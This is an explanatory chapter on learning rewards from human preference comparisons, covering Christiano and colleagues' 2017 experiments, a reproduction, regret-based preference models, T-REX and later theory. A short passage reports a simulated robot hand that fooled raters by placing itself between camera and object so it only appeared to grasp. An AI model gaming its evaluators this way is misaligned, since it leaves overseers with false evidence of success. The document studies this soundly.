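$$\hat P(A\succ B)=0.9\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(A)-\hat R(B))}}+0.05$$

They adjusted the model because people make mistakes at a constant rate, however obvious the right answer is. When two clips differ by 5 in score, the plain model predicts that the rater will pick the worse one about once in 150 queries, and the adjusted model about once in 18. With the adjustment, a wrong answer there also has only about a ninth as much effect on the reward model. Wilson and colleagues' learner had no such protection against a mistaken keypress.

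The reward model still has to turn labels on whole clips into rewards for single steps. Under the plain model, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the predicted reward is $1-\hat P$ at every step of the preferred clip and $-(1-\hat P)$ at every step of the rejected one. One answer therefore pushes up the predicted reward equally at all 25 steps of the preferred Atari clip, whether or not anything happened in them. The model learns to distinguish the steps only over many answers. Frames of empty road appear in preferred and rejected clips alike, so their pushes roughly cancel, while frames in which the agent overtakes a car appear mostly in preferred clips. Distinguishing steps this way is much easier with 25 of them than with the 2,000 of a maze run in 2011. The method assumes that the rater's verdict reflects a sum over the clip, which researchers began to question in the following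 years.

Comparisons do not determine the reward's zero point, so the program shifts the predicted rewards to a mean of zero. It also rescales them to a fixed standard deviation, which keeps their size steady for the policy algorithm while the reward model changes.

A network of this kind can easily memorize a few hundred answers. To prevent that, Christiano and colleagues held back $1/e$ of the answers (about 37%). They adjusted the penalty on large weights during training, aiming to keep the loss on the held-back answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the others.

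The program trained three such models, each on its own random draw from the answers, and used their average as the reward. To choose which pairs of clips to send the rater, it drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each model predict the answers, and sent those on which the predictions varied most. If the three models give clip $A$ a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of winning, the variance is about 0.11. If all three predict 0.5, the variance is zero and the program doesn't send the pair. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation to the model's uncertainty.

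### Removing hints from the tasks

Many benchmark tasks end an episode as soon as the robot falls over or the player dies, and these endings reveal part of the goal even to an agent that never sees the reward. Suppose the reward model has learned nothing and gives 1 for every step. A one-legged robot would collect 50 if it fell after 50 steps and 1,000 if it stayed up for 1,000 steps. The agent would learn to balance, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute this to the raters' feedback.

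The reward's undetermined zero point makes this worse. Both clips in a query have the same length, so adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every step changes none of the predicted answers. If all episodes also have the same length, the constant doesn't change which policy is best either. But if the agent can end an episode early, the constant adds $c$ times the episode's length to the return. A positive $c$ then encourages the agent to prolong the episode and a negative $c$ encourages it to end the episode early, even though no rater expressed a preference for either.

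Christiano and colleagues removed all episodes of variable length. In the robot tasks, falling over no longer ended the episode. Instead, it incurred a penalty in the task reward, which the agent had to learn about from the answers. Atari games still restarted after a death, but the agent received no signal of this and experienced one endless episode. In every game except Pong, the scripted teacher's reward included a penalty for each ending. Christiano and colleagues also covered the score in all seven games, the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, because a network could have inferred the reward from them.

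The standard robot tasks penalize large torques, the turning forces at the joints. A person watching a video can't see torque, so Christiano and colleagues dropped this penalty from the task reward. That is reasonable, but it also removed a part of the reward on which a person and the scripted teacher would have disagreed. The gap between them might have been wider on the original tasks.

### What the contractors were told

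For most tasks, the raters were contractors with no experience of the task. One of the researchers rated the clips for two of the robots, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short. A rater saw two clips and chose left, right, "tie" or "can't tell", with the arrow keys as shortcuts. Answers took 3 to 5 seconds on average.

The contractors' general instruction was to choose the clip "in which better things happen", and a guide defined better things for each task. For Hopper, the one-legged robot, movement to the right came first, and height mattered only if the two clips were roughly tied. For Reacher, an arm that should touch a dot, the guide also explained how to weigh distances over a whole clip. Being near the dot for a while and then far from it was worse than staying at an intermediate distance throughout. A squared-distance penalty has this property, because distances of 0 and 2 give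 a total penalty of 4, while two distances of 1 give a total of 2. The raters were non-experts in that they knew nothing about reinforcement learning, but the guide described much of the task reward to them in words.

For Atari, the contractors first had to play the game for five minutes, because short clips are hard to follow for somebody who doesn't know it. They then had to judge only what they saw, ignoring whether one agent had more lives or had reached a later level. They were to treat an agent's play as average if it was already dead when the clip began, and as definitely bad if it died during the clip.

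These rules addressed the problem of unequal starts, which Wirth and colleagues described the same year. A rater who follows them judges the clip and ignores the luck that came before it. Christiano and colleagues take their results as evidence that this works even with raters who don't understand the algorithm. They did not measure how well the contractors followed the rules, or how often two contractors agreed about the same pair. The 10% allowance for random answers was an assumption about the contractors' errors.

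### Seven hundred answers for a robot

The eight robot tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and ranged from balancing a pendulum to walking on four legs. For each task, Christiano and colleagues trained an agent on 700 human answers and others on 350, 700 or 1,400 answers from a scripted teacher, which always chose the clip with the higher partial return. They also trained agents directly on the task reward.

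With 700 labels the method nearly matched training on the task reward in all eight tasks, although its results varied more. With 1,400 scripted labels it did slightly better than training on the task reward, even though those labels contain no information that isn't in the reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gives the agent more guidance, because it also assigns positive values to behaviour that usually leads to reward a little later. In the conference version, they added more mundane explanations, such as small changes in the relative scale of the rewards.

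Human answers were between half as useful as scripted ones and equally useful, depending on the task, except on Ant, the four-legged robot, where they were clearly more useful. The researchers' guide told the contractors to prefer an upright robot, and to choose the faster one only if both or neither stood up. The benchmark's reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less effective. The human advantage on Ant therefore came at least partly from the guide's wording, which gave the contractors a better-designed goal than the benchmark's.

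Each scripted result on the robots is an average over five training runs, but each human result is from a single run, so a difference between "half as useful" and "equally useful" could partly be luck. In Hopper, progress was also irregular because one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule.

### Atari, where people did worse and better

The seven Atari games were harder. Human raters gave 5,500 answers per game, and Christiano and colleagues again compared the results with those of a scripted teacher and of training on the task reward. (The text on Atari gives 350, 700 or 1,400 scripted labels, apparently carried over from the robot experiments, since the results it goes on to describe used 3,300 and more.)

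With the scripted teacher, the agent matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider and Pong after 3,300 labels. In Seaquest and Qbert it approached that level more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout it never caught up, although it often passed the first level of Space Invaders and scored 20 points in Breakout, or 50 with enough labels. DeepMind's harsher account of the project, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), lists Breakout and Qbert as games in which the system failed to work at all.

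In most games, human feedback worked about as well as the scripted teacher's or slightly worse, and it often matched the results from 40% fewer scripted labels (about 3,300 instead of 5,500). Christiano and colleagues name three possible causes: mistakes, contractors who judged by different standards within the same run, and contractors who worked at uneven hours. Uneven hours are a problem because if someone answers a thousand queries in one sitting, the clips all show the agent at about the same stage of training, and later stages get few labels. The scripted teacher avoids this because it answers immediately.

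The clearest failure was Qbert, a game in which a character hops around a pyramid of blocks and changes their colour. With human raters the agent did not get past the first level, whereas with the scripted teacher it came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch. That would not affect the scripted teacher, which rates clips by their points.

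In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human feedback did better than those trained on the scripted teacher's feedback or the task reward. The agent scores by overtaking other cars, which it rarely does when driving at random. Two clips without overtaking both earn zero, so the scripted teacher rates them as equal. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards the next car, which helped the agent learn to reach and overtake its first car. The result was comparable to that of DQN, an older DeepMind algorithm, and Leike and colleagues describe it as superhuman.

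Enduro and Ant show that a person can contribute more than a scripted teacher. They also complicate the way Christiano and colleagues measured success. In their paper, a reward function generates a rater's preferences if the rater always prefers the clip with the higher total reward. They score the agent on the task reward, assuming it generates the rater's preferences. The Enduro contractors preferred clips of a car catching up over clips of a car falling behind, although both earned zero points. The task reward therefore did not generate their preferences, and the agent's high score shows only that pursuing what they liked also earns points.

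The most exploration-heavy Atari games remained for a follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), which combined comparisons with demonstrations.

### A backflip without a score

The method is most useful where no task reward exists, and Christiano and colleagues demonstrated it on three such tasks. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 answers in less than an hour. A simulated cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 answers. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 answers to drive alongside the other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it.

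The researchers started from a goal in plain words and rated the clips themselves. Nobody could score the resulting agents, so the researchers published videos for others to judge. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares the backflip trained on the researchers' answers with one trained on a reward they spent two hours writing by hand. The handwritten formula multiplied backward rotation by a factor for height and a few smaller terms. It also produced a flip, but the researchers, who had done the training themselves, judged it much less elegant.

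According to the paper, the researchers did the rating themselves for all three new behaviours, including the backflip, which Leike and colleagues mention as something a non-expert can teach. Contractors worked only on tasks that already had a reward function. The experiments therefore show that non-experts can teach such a task from a written guide, and that experts can teach a new one. No experiment tested whether non-experts could teach a task without a reward function.

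OpenAI also describes a case in which the raters were fooled. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. The allowance for random answers does not correct this kind of error, because every rater errs in the same direction and more answers reinforce the error. A scripted teacher with access to the positions of the hand and the object would not make this mistake.

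### Which parts mattered

Christiano and colleagues removed the parts of the method one at a time to find out what each contributed. All these tests used scripted labels, 700 per robot task and about 5,500 per game.

When the researchers collected all the labels at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played endless rallies. The early clips show an agent that can hardly hit the ball, so the reward model learns about missing but little about winning. Once the agent improves, it meets situations that no rater has judged, and Leike and colleagues explain that the model may then predict too much reward for them. If labelling had continued during training, raters would have seen the rallies and could have corrected the model.

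Choosing queries by disagreement among the reward models helped less than the work since 2012 might suggest, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann had reached a similar view of elaborate query selection a year earlier. Another test used one reward model instead of three, but it can't isolate the benefit of averaging, because without an ensemble the queries also had to be chosen at random.

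In another test, the scripted teacher reported each clip's exact partial return instead of comparing clips, and the reward model learned to predict that number. Comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks, although an exact number contains more information than a choice. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the rewards, which varies so much that predicting the numbers is difficult. In Atari, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better. They used comparisons mainly because people give them more consistently than scores, which this test couldn't check because the scripted teacher's scores were always exact.

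Clip length mattered a great deal. Christiano and colleagues tried single frames instead of clips, only on the robot tasks, and would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. A longer clip taught the model more per query but less per frame, so the best length depends on how long people take to answer, which a scripted teacher could not have shown. Raters spent most of their time on very short clips just working out what they were looking at, but for longer clips the time grew roughly in proportion to length. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clip in the proportional range, since cutting clips below one or two seconds would have saved raters hardly any time.

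### Building it again

OpenAI published a version of the system called RL-Teacher. According to OpenAI's *gathering human feedback*, it included the reward model, an example agent and a web page for raters, in under 1,000 lines of code, not counting the agents. Matthew Rahtz built the system from scratch as a side project, which took him eight months instead of the three he had planned. He described the work in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018).

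He spent a couple of those months on a fault in how his program normalized rewards and images. The reward model predicted the answers well throughout, but the agent did not learn. Later he corrected a mistake in the reward model's training, and the agent then stopped learning, although the model's accuracy looked unchanged. Accuracy on comparisons was therefore a poor guide to whether a reward model could train an agent.

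He also found that settings he had believed to be sound worked in only one of three runs on the simple task of moving a dot to the centre of a square. The original study's results with human raters came from single runs, so they look fragile. His code repository, *learning from human preferences*, lists the tasks he got working: the dot and Pong with scripted answers, and driving level with other cars in Enduro with human answers.

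### Did it save human time?

At 3 to 5 seconds per answer, 700 comparisons take between 35 and 58 minutes, and 5,500 take between 4.6 and 7.6 hours. Christiano and colleagues report that the rating took between 30 minutes and 5 hours, so the Atari raters must have spent close to 3 seconds per answer. The 5,500 comparisons cover 275,000 time steps, about half a percent of the 50 million that the agent played.

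In the preprint, Christiano and colleagues calculated that five hours of rating at the American minimum wage cost about $36, and a day of computing about $25. They concluded that asking for fewer labels would soon bring little benefit. But Leike and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the paper, wrote that the method would need fewer comparisons before it could be used in the real world.

According to the preprint, its experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as those of Akrour and colleagues in 2012 and 2014, but less than ten times as much human time. The figure for comparisons is about right, since 700 is 47 times the 15 that APRIL needed and 5,500 is 367 times.

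The claim about time is harder to check because programs gave nearly all the answers in those two papers, but one can estimate how long a person would have taken. The longest demonstrations that Akrour and colleagues report in *Programming by Feedback* were bicycle rides of up to 30,000 steps. At the simulator's usual hundredth of a second per step, a ride that long lasts five minutes. Sixteen rides, enough for 15 comparisons with the best so far, would take 80 minutes if none ended in a fall. Rating the robot tasks of 2017 took less time than that, and rating the Atari games took three to six times as much. But a bad rider falls within 300 steps, or three seconds. If fewer than six of the sixteen rides lasted to the end and the rest ended in such early falls, even the fastest Atari raters would have taken more than ten times as long as someone watching the rides.

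The 2013 docking robot, which the claim does not mention, did have human raters. Akrour and colleagues showed them runs of 80 time steps, and the robot's camera took four images a second. If each step took one image, a run lasted 20 seconds, and the six runs needed for five answers took two minutes, plus the time to put the robot back. Even 35 minutes is long compared with two. But that robot had an easier task, and counting answers leaves out the time spent preparing its 16 states.

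In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues drop the comparison of total time and say only that whole trajectories would need about ten times as much human time per answer. That is a fair middle figure, since a 20-second run takes four to seven times as long as one of their answers and a full bicycle ride takes 60 to 100 times as long.

The table sets the methods side by side. Their counts come from tasks of very different difficulty.

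| Method | Unit compared | Rater | Form of reward | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | Whole runs | Program | Linear in a histogram of sensor states | 39 runs, ranked (maze) |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2011 | Actions, tried out in simulation | Program | None; a ranking of actions | 60 per patient state (cancer task) |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 (APRIL) | Whole runs | Program | Linear in a histogram | About 15 |
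| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Clips from a shared start, mostly 10 steps | Program | None; distance from a hidden policy | 50 (mountain car) |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2013 | Whole runs of 80 steps | The researchers | Linear in 16 states | 5 |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | Whole runs | Program; not stated for the Nao robot | Linear in features | 2 to 30 |
| Daniel and colleagues, 2014 | Single grasps, rated with numbers | People | Gaussian process | 6 to 27 ratings |
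| Wirth and colleagues, 2016 | Whole runs | Program | Linear in features built by the learner | About 15 (acrobot) |
| Sadigh and colleagues, 2017 | Driving scenes generated for the query | Program, then people | Linear in features | One at a time; ten per batch in the 2018 version |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Clips of 1 to 2 seconds with different starts | Contractors, the researchers, program | Neural network | 700 (robots), 5,500 (Atari), 800 to 1,300 (new behaviours) |

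## What a judgment of a clip or a whole run can reveal, 2018 to 2026

Clips and whole runs differ in how much human time they take and in what a learner can infer from their labels. Even if raters answered unlimited queries, some reward functions would still predict exactly the same answers, so the learner couldn't choose between them. This is harmless if the same behaviour is best under all of them, but sometimes different functions favour different behaviours.

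### A label on a run fixes only a sum

Suppose a task has three kinds of step, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Run $A$ contains one $x$ and one $y$, and run $B$ contains two $z$ steps. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers $A$ depends only on $r(x)+r(y)-2r(z)$. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ have rewards of 5, 0 and 1, the return is 5 for $A$ and 2 for $B$, and the rater picks $A$ with probability 0.95. Rewards of 0, 5 and 1 give the same returns and the same probability. Thousands of repeated comparisons would therefore give a precise estimate of the difference of 3 but would not show whether the reward of 5 came from $x$ or $y$.

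Comparing $B$ with a run that has two $x$ steps would resolve the ambiguity, and so would a clip that shows $x$ without $y$. If $x$ and $y$ always occur together, the ambiguity makes no difference, because both reward functions rank all runs in the same order. It becomes a problem when the agent finds a way to do one without the other.

A learner that has only labels on whole runs therefore needs a rule for dividing the credit among steps. Bewley and colleagues' reward model is a decision tree that sorts steps into groups. They estimate each run's return from the comparisons, spread it evenly over the run's steps, and set each group's reward to the average over its steps. Suppose two ten-step runs have estimated returns of 8 and 2. A group with six steps from the first run and two from the second gets a reward of $(6\times0.8+2\times0.2)/8=0.65$. Bewley and Lecue had found in earlier work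 that this rule was more robust than several more sophisticated ones.

### A constant that only unequal lengths expose

Comparisons of whole runs can reveal the zero point of the rewards, which matters when a run can end early. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every step changes the difference in returns between runs of lengths $L_1$ and $L_2$ by $c(L_1-L_2)$. This change is zero for clips of equal length, so comparing them can't reveal the constant.

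If a robot gets $-1$ for every step until it reaches a goal, a 10-step run has a return of $-10$ and a 15-step run has a return of $-15$. The rater picks the shorter run with probability 0.993. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes the returns to 10 and 15, and the probability falls to 0.007. A robot trained on this shifted reward would avoid the goal for as long as possible. A single comparison of the two runs is strong evidence against the shifted reward, but comparing three-step clips from the middle of the runs provides no evidence against it, because both clips in a pair have a partial return of $-3$ before the shift and 3 after it.

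Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In grid worlds where a run can end early, a learner that assumed partial return did catastrophically badly until they added a correction. They suggest this may partly explain why researchers often give all episodes the same length, although Christiano and colleagues did so to avoid giving the agent hints about the task.

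### Progress that cancels over a whole run

Another change to the reward has the opposite pattern. Assign a number $\phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state, and add the change in potential to each step's reward:

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\phi(s')-\phi(s)$$

Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that this *potential-based shaping* leaves the best policies unchanged. Over a sequence of steps, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the shaping terms sum to $\phi(s_L)-\phi(s_0)$. This sum is the same for two runs that share their start and end states, so it cancels when they are compared.

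In the robot example, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal. Shaping adds 6 to each of two runs that start six squares away and end at the goal, so the predicted answer stays the same. Now suppose the rater compares two three-step clips. In the first, the robot moves from six squares away to three, and in the second, it wavers and goes from four squares away to five. Without shaping, both partial returns are $-3$, so the model predicts an even split. Shaping adds 3 to the first clip and subtracts 1 from the second, which raises the predicted probability that the rater picks the first to 0.98.

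Judgments of equal-length clips don't reveal a constant added to the reward, even though it can change the best policy. They do reveal a shaping term, which doesn't affect the best policy. If raters favour visible progress, a reward model trained on clips will learn something like the shaped reward, even if the task reward gives nothing for progress.

### Two clips that both miss the goal

Knox and colleagues argue that people do judge clips this way. In one of their examples, two clips of two steps each start five squares from the goal. The robot walks towards the goal in one and away from it in the other. Neither clip reaches the goal and both have a partial return of $-2$, but most people would probably pick the one where the robot gets closer. The Enduro contractors of 2017 had likewise favoured cars that were catching up. In another example, a car speeds towards a brick wall but the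 clip ends before it hits, while a second car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward, so the car that is about to crash has the higher partial return.

They propose that people judge how far a clip falls short of the best the agent could have done. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that the best policy would collect from state $s$ onwards. If actions have predictable results, the *regret* of a clip is

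$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_0)-\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} r_t+V^*(s_L)\Bigr]$$

A clip's regret is the value available at its start, minus what the clip earned and the value still available at its end. The robot that walks away goes from five squares to seven, so its regret is $-5-(-2-7)=4$. The robot that approaches goes from five squares to three, so its regret is $-5-(-2-3)=0$. The regret model replaces the partial return in the Bradley–Terry formula with the negative of the regret, and predicts that the rater picks the approaching robot with probability 0.98.

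The negative of regret equals the partial return plus $V^*(s_L)-V^*(s_0)$, a shaping term with $V^*$ as the potential. Since $V^*$ is zero once a run is over, the regret and partial-return models predict the same preferences between complete runs from the same start.

When outcomes depend on chance, this formula gives a lucky gamble a low regret. The general version instead adds up $V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)$ over the steps, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ and acts optimally afterwards. The difference $Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$ is the *optimal advantage*, which is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. Buying a lottery ticket that costs more than its expected payout therefore adds to the regret, even if the ticket wins.

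### What perfect raters would reveal

Knox and colleagues also compared how much a learner could infer from the two kinds of answer if raters followed each model exactly and judged every possible pair of clips. Under the regret model, the learner can always recover the best policies. Only clips with no suboptimal actions have zero regret, so they rank highest and show which actions are optimal.

Partial return offers no such guarantee. Suppose an agent can end its run at once for a reward of $-3$ or take two steps with a reward of $-1$ each, and a rater who never errs compares single steps. The two-step route is better, with a total of $-2$. If each of its steps had a reward of $-2$ instead, the route would total $-4$, and stopping at once would be better. But the rater would give the same answers in both cases, because a single step at $-2$ is still better than one at $-3$. Knox and colleagues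 show how to construct such a task for any fixed clip length.

Gambles cause the same difficulty. Suppose an agent can play safe for 0 or take an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A rater who judges outcomes without error gives the same answers in both cases, preferring winning to safety and safety to losing. A rater who makes Bradley–Terry errors would in principle reveal the difference, because the error rate depends on the size of the prize. In practice the errors are too rare, since under the model this rater would prefer safety to winning about once in 60,000 queries for a prize of 11 and once in 8,000 for a prize of 9.

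### Fifty people and a delivery van

To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants learned that a van on a grid of 100 squares earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants practised driving the van, then each judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

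They measured fit by the average of $-\log P$ over answers not used for fitting. This loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, which correspond to an average probability (a geometric mean) of about 0.50, 0.54 and 0.57 for the recorded answer. Regret is therefore the better model, but neither predicts individual answers well. Part of the loss is unavoidable because participants could answer "same", and each such answer has a loss of at least 0.69 under either model.

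A second test supports the idea behind regret without relying on the whole formula. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, participants still tended to favour the one in which the van's prospects improved more from start to end.

The researchers then trained reward functions on subsets of the answers. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to a near-optimal policy. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret model did so more often. This comparison gave partial return an advantage, because the researchers had collected a second batch of answers solely to help it. Without that batch, partial return did worse than a policy that moved at random.

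The study used one small map, which is a narrow basis for a claim about people in general. The participants also knew the rewards and the aim, so they could estimate where a clip was heading. The model assumes that raters recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which becomes less plausible as a task gets harder. Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best route hard to find, so the model did well even though its assumption was partly false. They suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question.

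Regret is also harder to compute because $V^*$ depends on the reward the learner is still estimating. In principle, the learner has to solve the whole task again each time it adjusts that estimate. Knox and colleagues avoided this by preparing a set of policies and recording how much of each reward feature every policy collects from each state. For any reward weights, each policy's value is then a weighted sum of these amounts, and the highest value approximates $V^*$. This suits a grid world with a linear reward, but the researchers regard complex tasks as an open problem.

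### When an advantage passes for a reward

If people judge clips by regret, the success of methods that assume they judge by partial return needs explaining. Such a method fits a number to each step so that the sums over clips predict people's answers. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, showed that if the answers follow regret, these numbers are advantages, which the agent then maximises as if they were rewards.

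For the robot on its grid, the advantage function gives 0 for a step towards the goal, $-2$ for a step away and $-1$ for a bump into a wall, whereas the task reward is $-1$ for all three. The best policy stays the same when these values replace the task reward, because no run can total more than zero and only a run of optimal actions reaches zero. Learning becomes easier, since the agent no longer has to look ahead to find the best action. In 100 small grid tasks, Knox and colleagues found that agents learned faster from an advantage function fitted to 100,000 preferences than from the task reward.

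They suggest that this is why the partial return model works so well in practice. But the preferences in these experiments came from a program that followed the regret formula. The experiments therefore show that the mistake can be harmless, but not that it explains the results with human raters.

The undetermined constant can also do harm. If every learned value were higher by 1.5, the predicted preferences between clips of equal length would not change. But a step towards the goal would then earn 1.5 and a step away $-0.5$, so a robot that went back and forth would gain 1 on every round trip and never finish. If every loop loses reward, the agent instead tries to end the run, even in tasks where it should keep going.

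Knox and colleagues tested this over 1,080 training runs. They compared agents that maximised the learned function as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest learned value in each state. The two kinds of agent performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the total reward of the best loop correctly predicted which would do better.

One partial remedy is to let clips continue past the end of a run, with a reward of zero for each extra step. If a run ends after the first step of a three-step clip, that clip contains the constant once, while an ordinary clip contains it three times, so the constant affects the predictions again. This brought the highest value in each state closer to zero, but not to zero. Taking the best action directly avoids the problem and needs no reinforcement learning stage. However, a true reward function may remain valid when the environment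 starts to respond differently to the agent's actions, and taking the best action directly gives up that advantage.

### Steps whose value depends on the rest of the clip

Partial return and regret both add up one number per step, and that number depends only on what happens at that step. *Preference Transformer* (2023) drops this restriction. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to produce a reward $\hat r_t$ and an importance weight $w_t$ for each step. The score of a clip is

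$$\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$$

and the difference between two scores predicts the answer. The reward can depend on earlier steps, so opening a door can count for more if the agent has fetched a key first. The weight can depend on the whole clip, including what comes later. Suppose three steps have rewards of 0, 4 and 1. With equal weights of one third, the clip scores 1.7, but with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, it scores 3.3. The model can thus represent a rater who decides on the strength of one striking moment, which Akrour and colleagues had suspected of their expert in 2011.

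The method learned from real human preferences on standard navigation, locomotion and robot-arm tasks, and its agents solved complex tasks of each kind. But weighting the rewards makes the raters' answers harder to interpret. A large reward with a small weight can contribute as much to the score as a small reward with a large weight, so a good fit to the answers does not by itself show which moment the raters cared about.

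### Ranking whole runs, training on pieces

The learner need not train on the same unit that the rater judges. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) starts from a ranking of complete demonstrations, all of which may be poor. Its method, T-REX, repeatedly picks two demonstrations, cuts a piece from each at random, and labels the piece from the higher-ranked demonstration as the better one. It then trains a neural network on these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss.

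Many of the labels are wrong. If a robot walks well for 900 steps and then falls, the piece that shows the fall still gets the good rank of the whole run. The method relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones. It produces a lot of training data from few judgments. Twelve ranked demonstrations form 66 pairs, and if each demonstration has 1,000 steps, they yield about 60 million different pairs of 50-step pieces. These pairs contain no more human judgment than the original 66, but the network can learn from far more combinations of states.

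In the tests on simulated robots, Brown and colleagues took demonstrations from the early training of an ordinary agent and used the task reward as a scripted teacher to rank them. For each task they kept only the worst runs, between 9 and 40 of them, and trained five networks on 5,000 pairs of clips each. They then trained a new agent to maximise the average of the networks' outputs, with the benchmark's usual penalty for large torques. Across the robot and Atari tasks, the agent often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. Its training needed no further queries, whereas the 2017 method required thousands of answers during training.

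Brown and colleagues also found that T-REX tolerates considerable errors in the ranking. It even worked without a rater when they ranked a learner's attempts by time, assuming that later attempts are mostly better.

### What theory guarantees for one label per run

These experiments show that labels on whole runs can be enough, but not how many a learner needs. From 2021, several groups derived guarantees. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, studied a learner that receives only "good" or "bad" at the end of each run. They assumed that a formula with unknown parameters generates these labels, and gave an efficient algorithm whose total shortfall from the best policy grows more slowly than the number of runs. If the total grew with the square root of the number of runs, for example, the average shortfall per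 run would be ten times smaller after 10,000 runs than after 100.

*Dueling RL* (2021) studies preferences between two trajectories. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, group it with studies of learners that collect their own runs, and cite it for rewards that are linear in a run's features, with Bradley–Terry answers. Their own paper studies *offline* learning, in which the learner has only a fixed set of runs and answers. They assume that the probability of preferring a run rises with its advantage in reward, but this reward may be any function of the whole run, not only a sum over steps.

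Their algorithm keeps every reward function that explains the answers nearly as well as the best one. It scores each policy by the least favourable of these functions and chooses the policy with the highest score. Because comparisons reveal only differences, the algorithm measures each policy's return relative to a reference set of runs. Otherwise, two reward functions that differ by 100 on every run would assign a policy different values even though they predict the same answers.

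Zhan and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed to match a target policy is polynomial, as long as the data *cover* that policy. Whole runs are hard to cover. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two possible actions at each, and the data come from an agent that picks every action by coin toss. Each action appears at each step in half the runs, but any particular sequence of 20 actions appears in only about one run in a million. Zhan and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that some such condition is necessary and that it differs from the one in ordinary reinforcement learning.

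### Why totals can be enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show that the condition becomes much weaker if the reward is a sum over steps. They compare *outcome supervision*, where the data give only each run's total reward, with *process supervision*, where the data give a reward for every step. Their method fits step rewards to the totals in one half of the data, uses them to estimate the step rewards in the other half, and passes the result to any offline learning algorithm.

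They assume that the set of candidate reward functions $\mathcal R$ includes the true one and that no run has a total above 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned reward then misjudges the expected return of a policy $\pi$ by at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps per run and $n$ the number of runs. The coefficient $C$ compares how often the policy and the data visit the same state and action, and takes the largest such ratio. In the coin-tossing example $C$ is at most 2, while the corresponding ratio for whole runs can reach a million.

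The proof has to rule out errors in the learned rewards that cancel in the recorded runs but add up in new ones. Suppose every run passes through the same doorway, with two routes to it and two routes onwards, and the data contain three of the four combinations. If the learned reward gets all three totals right, both routes to the doorway must have the same error, and both routes onwards must have the opposite error. The total for the unrecorded fourth combination is then right as well. The learner may still assign reward to the wrong half of the run, but this doesn't affect which policy is best.

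The argument holds only if different runs pass through the same states. When a language model writes text, each state contains everything written so far, so two texts that have diverged never reach the same state again and the improvement disappears.

Jia and colleagues extend the result to Bradley–Terry preferences, but the number of comparisons in their bound grows exponentially with the largest possible return. When that return goes from 1 to 2, the number rises by a factor of about 220. They attribute this to the Bradley–Terry model rather than to their proof. If two runs differ widely in return, raters nearly always pick the better one, so their answers contain little information about how much better it is. The gamble with a prize of 9 or 11 had the same problem.

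They also prove that the advantage function of any policy, not only the optimal one, can serve as a step-by-step reward. The expected return $Q$ after an action is not a safe substitute, because it includes future reward, which can be counted again at later steps. Suppose an agent can take 1 point now and nothing later, or nothing now and 0.6 points at the next step. The slower option has a $Q$ of 0.6 at both steps, so it totals 1.2 and beats the better option, which totals 1. For a policy that picks each option half the time, the advantages are 0.2 and $-0.2$ at the first step and zero afterwards, which ranks the two correctly.

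### The exact price, and where it explodes

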